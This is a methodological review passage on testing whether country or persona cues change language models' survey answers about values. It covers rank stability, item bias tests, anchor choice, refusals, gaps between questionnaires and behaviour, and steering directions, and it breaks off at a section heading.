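In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) looked for stability in how the models ranked rather than in their scores. They gave 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models, 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable actions. One action reflects secular or emancipative values, and a model's score is the share of times it chooses that action. The scenarios cover seven themes and put the model in four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing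 for a person and judging another person's behavior. No prompt gave the model a nationality.

Scores depended heavily on the role. The models chose the secular or emancipative action 80% of the time when judging others and 57% of the time when acting as agents. The roles used different scenarios, so some of this gap may come from the scenarios themselves. A model's rank in one role had an average correlation with its rank in another of 0.65 on the emancipative scale and 0.35 on the secular scale. Both correlations are well above chance. Even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.80 and 0.56, because each role had its own small set of scenarios.

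Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models stays stable under these changes, but this is true mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but T-lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale.

Eleven of the models were also tested on the same scenarios in Russian. Rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 and 0.79, and average scores moved by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language had a much weaker effect here than on the survey questions. Concrete scenarios may be easier to translate than questions about abstract values, but one additional language is not enough to tell.

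The equivalent test for culture cues would rank countries instead of models. A researcher could check whether a model's Egyptian persona scores higher on obedience than its German one under every wording, even if changing the wording raises or lowers both scores. A consistent ranking would support the claim that the cue shifts scores in a consistent direction, but it would not support an estimate of the shift's size.

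### What randomised wording leaves unexplained

Suppose a researcher writes many versions of a prompt and picks one at random each time the model answers an item under a culture cue. The wording is then unrelated to the cue, apart from chance. If the average answers still differ between cues, the cue must have caused the difference, at least for prompts like those in the study. A comparison that uses only one prompt is weaker evidence because the effect might exist only for that wording.

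Randomisation does not show how the cue changed the answers. If an item has the same loading under both cues, then on average:

difference between cues = loading × value shift + difference in intercepts + difference in response bias

Changing the wording at random doesn't remove any of the three terms. If a cue made the model read one question differently, or choose high numbers more often, the resulting difference would appear in every paraphrase. More repeats may measure the sum of the three terms more precisely, but they can't separate the terms. Even the gain in precision can be small. In Didenko and colleagues' main run, most models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature zero, and the answers were so similar that the typical model's thousands of responses carried about as much information as 227 independent ones.

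A feature that never varies can also bias every answer in the same direction. In *GYROval*, the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. If the other scenarios follow the same pattern, a model that has no preference between the values but picks the second option 70% of the time would score about 67% instead of 50%, in every role and both languages. Reordering the options would expose this habit. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but the surviving records don't include the study's size or the models it covered.

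The noise-to-signal ratio can't detect this kind of bias either, and Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that it checks reliability, not validity. When told to answer as a person, GPT-4o rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability under all 30 of their prompts, including those that specified an "average" or "typical" person. Its ratio on that question was therefore zero, the best possible. But people's average ratings differ more between countries on this question than on any other World Values Survey question in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, so a constant 10 represents the average person poorly.

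Two stable results can contradict each other. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in 11 countries. It chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale had a neutral option, but favoured some countries over others when the researchers removed that option. Repeating only one version would have suggested either that the model values everyone equally or that it ranks nations, depending on the version.

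## Which items change under a culture cue

Invariance tests cover a whole scale at once. Researchers can also test a single item by matching respondents who hold the value equally strongly and checking whether their answers to that item still differ between culture cues.

### Testing one item

To match respondents, a researcher needs an estimate of how strongly each one holds the value. A simple estimate is the rest score, a respondent's average answer to the other items on the scale. Ordinal logistic regression, a method for predicting ordered answers, can then show whether the cue still matters:

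log-odds of answering k or higher = aₖ + b₁ × rest score + b₂ × cue + b₃ × rest score × cue

Suppose the item is about obedience and the cue is coded 0 for German and 1 for Egyptian. The aₖ terms reflect how often respondents choose each option, and b₁ measures how strongly the item follows the rest of the scale. For an unbiased item, b₂ and b₃ should be zero, because respondents with the same rest score should give similar answers under either cue.

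If only b₂ differs from zero, the gap between the cues is constant. Researchers call this uniform differential item functioning, and it corresponds to a difference in intercepts. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes it as a constant shift between the two groups' response curves. With a b₂ of 0.7, the odds of a higher answer are about twice as high under the Egyptian cue, whether the respondent is obedient or rebellious.

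If b₃ differs from zero, the gap depends on the latent value, which corresponds to a difference in loadings. Suppose b₂ is 0, b₃ is 0.5 and the rest scores are standardised. The Egyptian cue then multiplies the odds of a higher answer by 1.6 for a respondent one standard deviation above average and by 0.6 for one a standard deviation below. These effects can cancel out, so the item's average may hardly change.

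An item response model makes the same comparison but estimates the latent values and the items' properties together. In an example from *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), letting one test question's difficulty differ between two groups clearly improved the fit (χ² = 14.6). The corresponding test showed almost no sign that the gap varied with ability (χ² = 0.1), so the bias was constant across ability levels.

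Item response models also allow for noise in the answers, which is a serious problem for rest scores. When respondents under two cues have the same noisy rest score, their latent values still differ on average by part of the value shift. This leaves a false gap on the tested item:

false gap = loading × (1 − reliability of the rest score) × value shift

With a loading of 0.8, a reliability of 0.25 and a value shift of 0.5, the false gap is 0.3 points. Every item on the scale could then look biased in the same direction, even though only the value changed.

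Simulated respondents can easily be this noisy. Wang (2026, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*) repeatedly simulated survey respondents with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Within countries, 95% of the variation in its answers was random variation between runs. With that much noise, the average of three answers has a reliability of at most about 0.14. Averaging many runs for each persona before matching would reduce the noise.

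As with the chi-square test, a large enough sample makes even a tiny gap statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than its significance. In a small sample, even a moderate gap can fail to reach significance, as happened with three questions that showed moderate differences by race in the quantum computing study. If the same personas answer under both cues, their two sets of answers are not independent, so the researcher should also resample whole personas when calculating the uncertainty.

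### Choosing the anchors

Matching on a rest score uses all the other items as anchors, so it fails if many of them are biased. Suppose six items reflect obedience equally well and the latent value is the same under both cues, but the Egyptian cue adds 0.6 points to some of the items. The table shows how biased each item appears after matching on the other five, ignoring random noise.

| Items with a real bias of +0.6 | Apparent bias of those items | Apparent bias of the unbiased items |
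|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| 4 of 6 | +0.24 | −0.48 |

When one item is biased, it stands out. When four are biased, the two unbiased items look worst.

Researchers often refine the anchors by removing the item with the largest apparent bias from the matching score, recalculating, and repeating until the remaining items agree. They then test the removed items against the remaining ones. If one item is biased, the procedure removes it and correctly finds no change in obedience. If four are biased, it removes the two unbiased items instead. The four biased items agree perfectly, so the researcher wrongly concludes that obedience rose by 0.6.

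Value questionnaires have too few items per value to allow much of this kind of refinement. The short Portrait Values Questionnaire has only two items for most values, so each of those items has only one possible anchor. Pooling the six items on security, conformity and tradition gives each item five anchors, but if a cue really raised tradition and not security, the tradition items would then look biased.

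The questions behind the World Values Survey's cultural map are often single items rather than parts of a scale. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the answers to one item and each respondent's group. The paper advises against using it when a scale with several items is available, and the test can't distinguish a difference in loading from a difference in the spread of the latent responses. Without other items to match respondents on, separating a value shift from item bias depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

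A researcher could start with anchor items that worked similarly for people in the countries being compared. Repeating the test with different anchors shows how much the result depends on that choice. If an item looks biased with one set of anchors but not the other, the evidence of bias is weak.

### A test on simulated men and women

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, tested for item bias in this sense. The researchers told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude to answer the CES-D, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression, as people from different demographic groups. They analysed the answers with a generalised partial credit model, an item response model for ordered options. Some items showed bias by gender, but the pattern differed from that in human data.

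The researchers suspect that sampling variation caused more of this than the items' wording did. That is plausible, because testing each of the questionnaire's 20 items separately in four models would take 80 tests, and about four would be significant at the 5% level even if no item were biased. Replication would help separate chance from real bias, since a chance result should not keep appearing on the same item.

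In *Gender- and age-bias in CES-D when measuring depression in China*, Zhu and Chiu analysed answers from 34,762 Chinese people aged 10 to 99. They found gender bias on only one item, about crying, and age bias on six. If women are more likely than equally depressed men to report crying, a faithful simulation should show the same bias.

The conference study shows that researchers can run an item-bias test on personas. It is weak evidence about culture cues because it covered symptoms rather than values and found bias by gender.

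### Uneven accuracy is not item bias

Other studies compare a model's answers with people's, item by item. They show where a simulation is accurate, but not whether an item works the same way under two cues.

Wang's study has the widest coverage, with 42 questions from the European Social Survey, 30 countries and 685 real respondents per country. Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions as these respondents would, based on descriptions of their backgrounds. When the descriptions given to Qwen contained only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did equally well.

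The results varied widely between items. With a full profile of 20 facts, the correlation was 0.82 for trust in the police but −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Random variation can't explain this difference, because repeating a run typically changed an item's correlation by only 0.06. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 items.

Ten of those 11 items had reversed scales, such as 1 for "agree strongly" and 5 for "disagree strongly". The prompts gave only the numbers, so Qwen apparently took 5 to mean strong agreement. Wang then labeled both ends of the scale in words. With only numbers, adding the country's name had made the ranking worse on ten items with reversed scales. With the labels, it improved the ranking on eight of them. Llama showed a similar pattern.

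Misreading a scale is a prompt artifact, and it need not cause item bias between cues. If Qwen misreads a scale the same way whether it is cued as a Dane or a Spaniard, the item has the same loading under both cues, with the wrong sign. A matched comparison of the two cues would then find no bias, even though a comparison with people would find severe bias. Misread items still distort the rest score, so a researcher should fix them before testing the other items.

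Wang also suggests that models reflect what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents report about themselves. The models did well on trust in institutions, but their answers on health, household income and safety after dark were backwards. Those three questions also had reversed scales, however, so they are poor evidence for this explanation.

A more detailed persona can also raise or lower a model's accuracy on an item. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave 31 World Values Survey questions to Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B. Some prompts had no persona, while others described a real American respondent using up to eight characteristics, including age, religion and income. Llama matched the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one.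 Qwen's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 39.8% with a persona. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

Most items stayed close to their original accuracy, but a few changed a lot. Personas increased exact matches for both models on the item about confidence in the United Nations, but Llama's answers were no closer on average, so its remaining errors must have been at least as large as before. Each persona answered each item only once, so some of these changes may be noise.

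Answers can change even when accuracy stays the same. For example, if a persona moves an answer from one point too high to one point too low, the answer changes by two points but the size of the error does not change. The study also cannot show which items change with nationality, because all the respondents were American.

How useful an item is as an input can also differ between countries. Abels and colleagues built personas from people's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map, then tested how well the personas predicted other answers. They calculated each question's Shapley value, which is the average effect on prediction error of adding it to different combinations of the other questions. Including the postmaterialism index, which measures priorities such as free speech over economic security, reduced the error for Japan and Sweden but increased it for Colombia and Puerto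 Rico.

One explanation is that postmaterialism is linked to different attitudes in different countries, while the models apply much the same associations everywhere. This would be a useful finding about the models' knowledge, but it is not item bias, because the index was part of the persona, not a question the models answered under each cue. All ten questions reduced the average error across countries.

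When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same profiles in Lithuanian and English, answers differed by an average of 0.26 points per item. Some of this difference may be item bias from translation, but a general tendency to choose higher numbers in one language could also contribute. The researchers did not match respondents on the rest of the scale, so the result doesn't show why the answers changed.

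### Flattened and exaggerated differences

A simulation can make countries too similar or too different even when it matches each country's answers fairly well. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a way to tell these errors apart. For each question, they compare every country's distribution of answers with the average distribution across countries. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and average it over countries and questions. Their measure is then:

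CDP = divergence between simulated countries / divergence between real countries

A value below 100% means that the model flattens the differences, and a value above 100% means that it exaggerates them.

They tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and on a 50-item personality test in three. A prompt that said only where the person was born and lives gave values of 184% to 501%. Detailed personas with randomly chosen traits, beliefs and habits gave 14% to 59%. These personas usually matched each country's answers best, so choosing a method by that match alone would have favored the one that most reduced the differences between countries. Some of this reduction may come from the design, because the traits were chosen independently of the country.

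The percentages overstate how much the differences grow or shrink. When Chae and colleagues moved real countries' answers 20% of the way towards the average, CDP fell to 62% for the World Values Survey. When they increased the deviations by 50%, it rose to between 231% and 254%. CDP therefore changes roughly with the square of the deviations, so a value of 400% means that the deviations are about twice as large as in people.

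CDP can also be high when the average answers are exactly right. Suppose Germans average 3 and Kenyans average 4, with wide disagreement in both countries. A model that answers 3 for every German and 4 for every Kenyan reproduces the averages, but its two distributions don't overlap, so CDP rises above 100%. The short prompt is particularly prone to this problem because all 300 simulated respondents from a country receive the same description.

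CDP can't identify item bias because it averages over questions and doesn't match respondents. It also doesn't account for direction, so a model that swapped the German and Kenyan answers would score a perfect 100%. Chae and colleagues add that translation and response styles can affect the human differences. Calculating the ratio for each question would at least show whether the exaggeration affects the whole questionnaire or only a few items, and a researcher could then test those items for bias.

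### Refusals

An item can look biased because a model refuses to answer it under one cue. Suppose half the personas would answer 1 and half would answer 3, for an average of 2. If the model refuses to answer for half of the personas that would answer 1, the remaining answers average 2.33. If this happens only under the Egyptian cue, the cue appears to raise the answer by a third of a point, although the model's underlying answers are the same. Matching on the rest score does not remove this gap when refusal depends on the answer.

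Some models refuse mainly on particular questions, as Llama 3.1 8B did with homosexuality and abortion in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each question 20 times without a culture cue, and excluded the eight questions to which at least one model never gave a usable answer. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were among the questions that people skipped most often. Excluding the eight questions lowered GPT-5.5's refusal rate from 4.6% to 0.4%, but Mistral Medium 3.5, set to high reasoning effort, stayed at about 11%, so its refusals were spread more widely.

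Researchers can analyse refusals as a separate outcome. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) collected free-text responses to 105 political statements. They first modelled how likely each statement was to produce a refusal, then the political direction of the remaining answers. GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B 55.02% of the time. Versions the researchers had trained to be left-wing or right-wing did so between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time.

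Both models are old, and newer ones can refuse much less often. The two-step approach is still useful for culture cues, because a researcher can test whether the cue changes refusals on an item before comparing the answers, but it does not recover the missing answers. Filling them in first with the lowest option and then with the highest gives a range for the true average under each cue. If the difference between cues could be either positive or negative within those ranges, the data do not show its direction.

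### Stereotyped topics

A culture cue may also have an especially large effect on items whose topic the model closely associates with the cued country. Suppose a Saudi cue raises most tradition items by 0.4 points but an item on religious customs by 1.2. After matching, the religious item would look biased by about 0.8. Yet the item may mean the same thing under both cues, with the model simply associating Saudi Arabia more strongly with religion than with tradition in general.

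A bare country cue may affect an item more when the item resembles something the country is known for. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from personas. Suchecki and Florès found that the persona detail closest in meaning to a question tended to dominate the answer. When they removed the most influential detail, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of 15 questions. They did not test whether bare country cues work the same way.

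Models can also infer a whole identity from one opinion. Abels and colleagues had a language model turn survey answers into short descriptions of a person, sometimes with instructions not to imply broader views, such as general conservatism from opposition to homosexuality. Descriptions written without those instructions predicted people's answers less accurately. A country cue that suggests one strongly held opinion could likewise change answers to related items.

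Human answers to the same item can show how much of the extra movement is a stereotype. If the model's score on the religious item rises 0.8 points more under a Saudi cue than its other tradition answers predict, but real Saudis score only 0.2 points higher than their other answers predict, the model has probably exaggerated a familiar association by 0.6 points.

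## Whether questionnaire changes appear in what the model writes and chooses

An Egyptian cue might raise a model's answers to every obedience item in proportion to the item's loading, with no sign of item bias or response bias. Even then, the rise could come from something the items share that is found only in questionnaires, such as wording that makes it obvious which value they measure. If the cue has really raised obedience, the change should also appear when the model, still answering as an Egyptian, advises a teenager who wants to leave home or decides whether a clerk should follow a strange order.

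In the measurement model, advice and choices are additional items with their own loadings. A choice that depends only weakly on obedience should change less than the questionnaire answers, but on average it should change in the direction the value predicts.

Most studies compare a model's questionnaire answers with its writing when there is no culture cue, rather than comparing how a cue changes each. Without a cue, a model might rate benevolence highest on the questionnaire but write mostly about security, and an Egyptian cue could still raise tradition in both. The answers and writing could also match without a cue, but the cue might change only the answers. A low correlation between questionnaire answers and writing is therefore only indirect evidence about culture cues.

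### Personas in questionnaires and in everyday replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared changes using demographic rather than national personas. They gave eight open models the 40-item and 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaires. For each of 104 real messages from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, they also calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five prewritten replies. They scored each value by averaging the log-probabilities of the replies linked to it.

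Without personas, the two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the 40-item questionnaire and the replies correlated at only 0.31. The researchers then gave seven of the models eight personas and compared the resulting changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means a persona changed the values in the same direction as the survey difference, and −1 means the opposite direction.

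| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.67 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | −0.68 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The questionnaire changes always tended in the same direction as the differences between real groups, but were about three times as large. The average for the replies was −0.03. Song and colleagues conclude that personas have no coherent effect on the replies and that questionnaires may overstate how well models simulate a group.

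However, the figures for replies follow a pattern. For gender, politics and education, the two personas in each pair have nearly equal and opposite figures, as we would expect if both personas changed the replies in much the same way. Men and women, for example, differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a shared change would resemble one group's difference and be the opposite of the other's. The researchers used a prompt with no persona as the baseline, so comparing the left-wing persona directly with the right-wing one would be a better test.

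The wording of the questionnaires probably explains some of the better results on them. When asked whether an item measured a particular value, the models did fairly well on the two value questionnaires (average F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect) but very badly on the replies (0.10). A model playing an 80-year-old can easily connect old age with an item about tradition, even if that association doesn't affect its advice. The reply scores are also imperfect, since they depend on style as well as values. A persona that made a model more colloquial would lower the probability of the most polished replies, whatever values they expressed.

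*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between self-reports and behavior for personality. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed (p = 0.67). This is weaker evidence about values because it concerns personality, and an agreeable person may well hold firm on a moral question.

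### How the replies got their value labels

Song and colleagues took the replies and their labels from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that aims to avoid guesswork about which value a text expresses. Han, Choi and colleagues recruited 681 people, who completed the 21-item questionnaire. About 46 of them rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts. A reply counts as a tradition item if people who rated it as more similar also tended to score higher on tradition, with a correlation above 0.3 that is significant at the 5% level.

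Earlier datasets mostly relied on annotators or language models to judge which value a text expressed, but a reply can sound traditional without appealing especially to traditional people. Han and colleagues checked samples from two of these datasets against people's own values, and only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels.

Han and colleagues' labels contain some error. They tested 520 replies against ten values, which gives 5,200 correlations. If none of the replies were related to any value, about 220 correlations would still pass the threshold by chance. Han and colleagues found 549, counting negative ones, so as many as two in five could be accidental. Accidental labels would make the reply profiles less distinct, which may be one reason the labels explained only about 4% of the variation in reply scores in Song and colleagues' data, no more than random labels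 would.

GPT-4o's ratings of these replies exaggerated some demographic differences, including those between men and women on conformity and tradition. This suggests that asking for a rating can bring out stereotypes even when the text doesn't make the value obvious. Song and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so the comparison is rough.

### Ratings, choices and free text without a culture cue

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 setups of open models on 5,144 situations without any culture cue. The models rated suggested responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own answers. They also completed the 40-item questionnaire. In the 14 setups with enough data, the median rank correlation between the profile from the questionnaire and the profile from the written answers was 0.04.

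Other measures in the same study agreed much more closely. The value profile from ratings of the suggested responses correlated at 0.73 with the profile from choices and at 0.43 with the one from free text, so asking for ratings may not be the main problem. The questionnaire portraits are abstract and unrelated to the situations, which could account for much of the drop from 0.43 to 0.04. Ratings and choices were also more likely to agree because they used the same responses with the same value labels, so any labelling errors affected both.

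Free text is also hard to score. One scoring program found no values in almost half of the written answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200. No setup met the researchers' standard for enough scorable text, so the free-text correlations are exploratory.

Contreras compared 25 models' self-reports about their habits with human ratings of their behavior. The models produced 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the five factors, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness (how cautious a model is), which had the most reliable human ratings but a correlation of −0.14. Verbosity had the highest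 correlation, 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be chance.

This result is weaker evidence about culture cues than it might seem. A model needs accurate information about itself to describe its own habits correctly, but it can answer as an Egyptian just by portraying the same kind of person in different tasks.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about using language models to score free text. Models' self-reports of responsiveness, roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. An evaluation that relied on model judges could therefore find agreement between self-reports and behavior that human raters would not.

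### Studies that name a country

The most direct evidence comes from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which gave models two tasks that both named a country. A model first stated how far it agreed with a value in a context such as health in Nigeria, then chose between two actions, one consistent with the value and one opposed to it. The study covered 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values.

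Shen and colleagues measured agreement between the model's stated values and its actions with the F1 score, and report a substantial gap. GPT-4o-mini scored highest overall, at 0.56, with 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. But its stated value and its action conflicted in only 15.5% of cases. F1 is low despite this because, under their coding, it ignores cases where the model accepted the value in both tasks, and these were the majority. Since the model accepted most values, many of its answers would have matched by chance. Corrected for this, their figures imply moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

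Even perfect agreement between the two tasks would not show that a country cue shifts values in both. A model that ignored the country and always favoured honesty would state that it values honesty and choose the honest action in all 12 countries. If the cue does shift values in both tasks, a value that rises between the American and Egyptian versions of the first task should also rise in the second. The study's data could partly test this, but the actions were written separately for each country. If the Egyptian "obedient" action is more reasonable than the American one, the model may choose it more often without valuing obedience more.

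Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested country personas and actions separately in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. Personas from six countries generally brought models' World Values Survey answers closer to those of people in those countries. For some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was clearer in the probabilities of the answer options than in their written answers. In the other test, models rated actions such as taking in a spouse's elderly parents, and these ratings mostly correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 with the matching survey answers. The researchers did not run the action test by country, so it can't show whether the personas changed the ratings.

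In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten questions behind the cultural map into dilemmas. For example, a question about religion became one about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with prompts for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

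A profile based on the country's average survey answers brought choices closer to the country's position on the map than the country name alone did, especially for Vietnam and India. For Llama, neither prompt significantly improved the results. The profile's advantage suggests that some models can apply stated survey answers to a concrete dilemma, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a country name alone. Dang and colleagues compared positions on the map, which could match even if the direct answer and the dilemma choice changed in different directions on some questions.

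### How closely stated values should predict choices

People don't always act on their stated values either, so a weak link between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices does not prove that the answers are meaningless. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models the 40-item questionnaire and a set of dilemmas based on Reddit posts, without culture cues. In each dilemma, the four possible actions expressed different values. Questionnaire scores and choices correlated at 0.41 for 47 Americans and 0.32 for ten models. These correlations were calculated across only ten values, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

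The dilemmas may explain part of the weak link. The ten models' choice profiles were almost identical and correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices. Most respondents probably picked whatever seemed sensible in the situation, so their values could have little effect on their choices.

But choices can change a lot when the prompt names a value. Four models picked the action that matched the named value 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did slightly worse when told instead to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, but no model's average fell by more than 3.9 percentage points. This task is easier than responding to a culture cue, because the prompt names the value and one of the actions was written to express it.

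Inconsistent answers also weaken the link. If two measures are noisy, the correlation we can expect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, complete the values questionnaire and decide how many coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more and those who scored higher on power gave less, but all the correlations were below 0.3. For Mixtral, the most stable model, the rankings of characters in different conversation topics correlated at only 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations. If we treat these figures as rough reliabilities, even a perfect link between values and donations would give a correlation of only about 0.37. Much of the apparent gap between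 questionnaire answers and donations may therefore come from the model playing its characters inconsistently.

Even if obedience scores correlate only modestly with behavior across individuals, a cue that raises the scores should still change behavior. Suppose a choice correlates at 0.3 with obedience, and a cue raises obedience by one standard deviation. The choice should then change by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. With about 175 independent simulated respondents under each cue, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting this change. If a much larger study found no change, researchers could reasonably doubt that the questionnaire had measured a general shift in obedience. They would also need to check the human baseline, because real Egyptians and Germans might make the same choice despite different obedience scores.

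### Value directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for values in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Dang and colleagues paired each dilemma with a secular and a traditional option, and averaged the difference between the activations for the two versions. This gave them a direction, v, which they could add to the activations while the model answered:

h′ = h + αv

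Here h is the original activations and α is the strength of the push. If a positive α makes secular choices more likely and a negative α makes them less likely, the direction has a causal effect on the choice. The size of that effect is analogous to a loading. If a value works the same way under two culture cues, the same push should change choices by a similar amount under both.

Didenko and colleagues came fairly close to testing this. They built one set of directions from text that named no country and applied it under the prompts for all four countries. They then built separate directions under each country's prompt. The two methods gave similar map positions for Llama and Gemma but different ones for Qwen, so a shared direction may be enough for some models but not others. This evidence is limited because they chose α to bring the model close to the target country, so two directions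 with different effects could lead to similar positions. They add that their work does not show whether different models use the same direction.

The directions were also not specific to one dimension. When Dang and colleagues pushed a model along one axis of the map, it moved 72% to 81% as far along the other. They point out that the two axes correlate among countries, at 0.47. If the axes have similar scales, that correlation would predict only about half as much movement on the second axis as on the first, so the dimensions seem to be more tightly linked in the models than in the human data. A direction labelled "secular" may partly represent a broad contrast between liberal and conservative societies. If a culture cue worked through the same direction, it would change obedience, trust and attitudes to abortion together, and the change could look like a shift in any one of them.

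A direction may also work only for the situations used to find it. Chetvergov and colleagues trained probes, simple statistical models that predict an answer from the activations. On a different collection of situations, probes that predicted ratings still worked, but probes that predicted choices typically did worse than a baseline with shuffled labels.

*BACH-V* (2026) tested whether probes carry over from abstract descriptions of values to concrete text, which is similar to the step from a questionnaire to everyday behavior. The probes did carry over, so the model seems to represent a value in a related way in both. Strengthening a value's representation also made the model more often judge concrete texts relevant to that value, but hardly changed its abstract value concepts. However, a model can judge that a story is about tradition without favouring tradition, and the paper reports no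 experiments with culture cues.

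## How an evaluation can separate value shifts from item bias and prompt artifacts

Paraphrases don't reveal item bias, and invariance tests can miss a uniform response bias, so an evaluation of a culture cue needs several tests on the same model. A full design has eight steps:

1. State what "changed value" means and which results would count against it.
2. Choose the respondents.
3. Combine the culture cues with placebo cues, paraphrases, option orders, languages and reversed items.
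4. Estimate how much variation comes from each factor and from its interaction with the cue.
5. Test configural, metric and scalar invariance if the answers vary enough.
6. Test single items for bias.
7. Compare the results with human answers to the same items in the same countries.
8. Check whether the change also appears in free text or choices.

### Deciding what to measure

"Obedience" can mean following rules, deferring to parents or accepting authority in general. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) distinguishes a broad idea like this (the background concept) from an explicit definition of it (the systematized concept). Without a definition, researchers can't tell whether an item about religious leaders is a biased measure of obedience or a good measure of one part of it.

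The evidence needed also depends on the claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates studies that describe a model's behavior from those that use a model to simulate people. Only claims about simulation need human data, so a study can describe how a model's answers differ between two cues without it.

Sühr and colleagues recommend tests that a false theory would probably fail. Predicting a difference between two cues is a weak test, because almost any two cues will produce slightly different answers. A stronger test is to predict that scores on forward items will rise, scores on reversed items will fall by a similar amount, and neither will change much under a placebo cue.

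For a claim about one model, the most useful respondents are personas that appear under every cue. The researcher has to decide which of their characteristics to specify. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one attribute of a persona can also change choices related to attributes the prompt leaves out. For example, an Egyptian cue might raise obedience partly because the model assumes that an Egyptian is religious. Stating how religious each persona is isolates the effect of nationality at that level of religiousness. Leaving it out gives the total effect of the cue, including what the model infers about religion. Both effects are reasonable to measure, but they can differ.

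### Combining the cues with other changes

In a crossed design, every culture cue appears with every wording, option order and language. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) crosses two of these factors. The researchers gave 20 models value questions in English and Chinese and told them they were Chinese citizens, American citizens or neither. This design can separate the effects of language and identity. The researchers gave each model the questions 20 times in every condition. Ten paraphrases in two option orders would have taken the same number of runs and also shown whether the effects depended on the wording.

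Paraphrases must not change the question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' writing, recommends asking two experts to confirm that the wordings are equivalent. It allows the wordings to differ in the role they give the model and in the answer format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is stricter and treats answer format as a separate factor, because changing the format may change what the test measures.

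The stricter rule is better for culture cues. "Answer as if you are from Egypt" and "How would someone from Egypt answer?" are different tasks, so averaging over them would mix role-play with prediction. Researchers can still vary how the prompt conveys the identity, such as by stating a nationality or a place of birth. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) examines how much such choices matter. But researchers should calculate results for each type of cue separately before combining them.

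It is also safer to ask each item in a new conversation. Contreras cites evidence that models' answers about themselves become more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answer more items.

### How much each factor contributes

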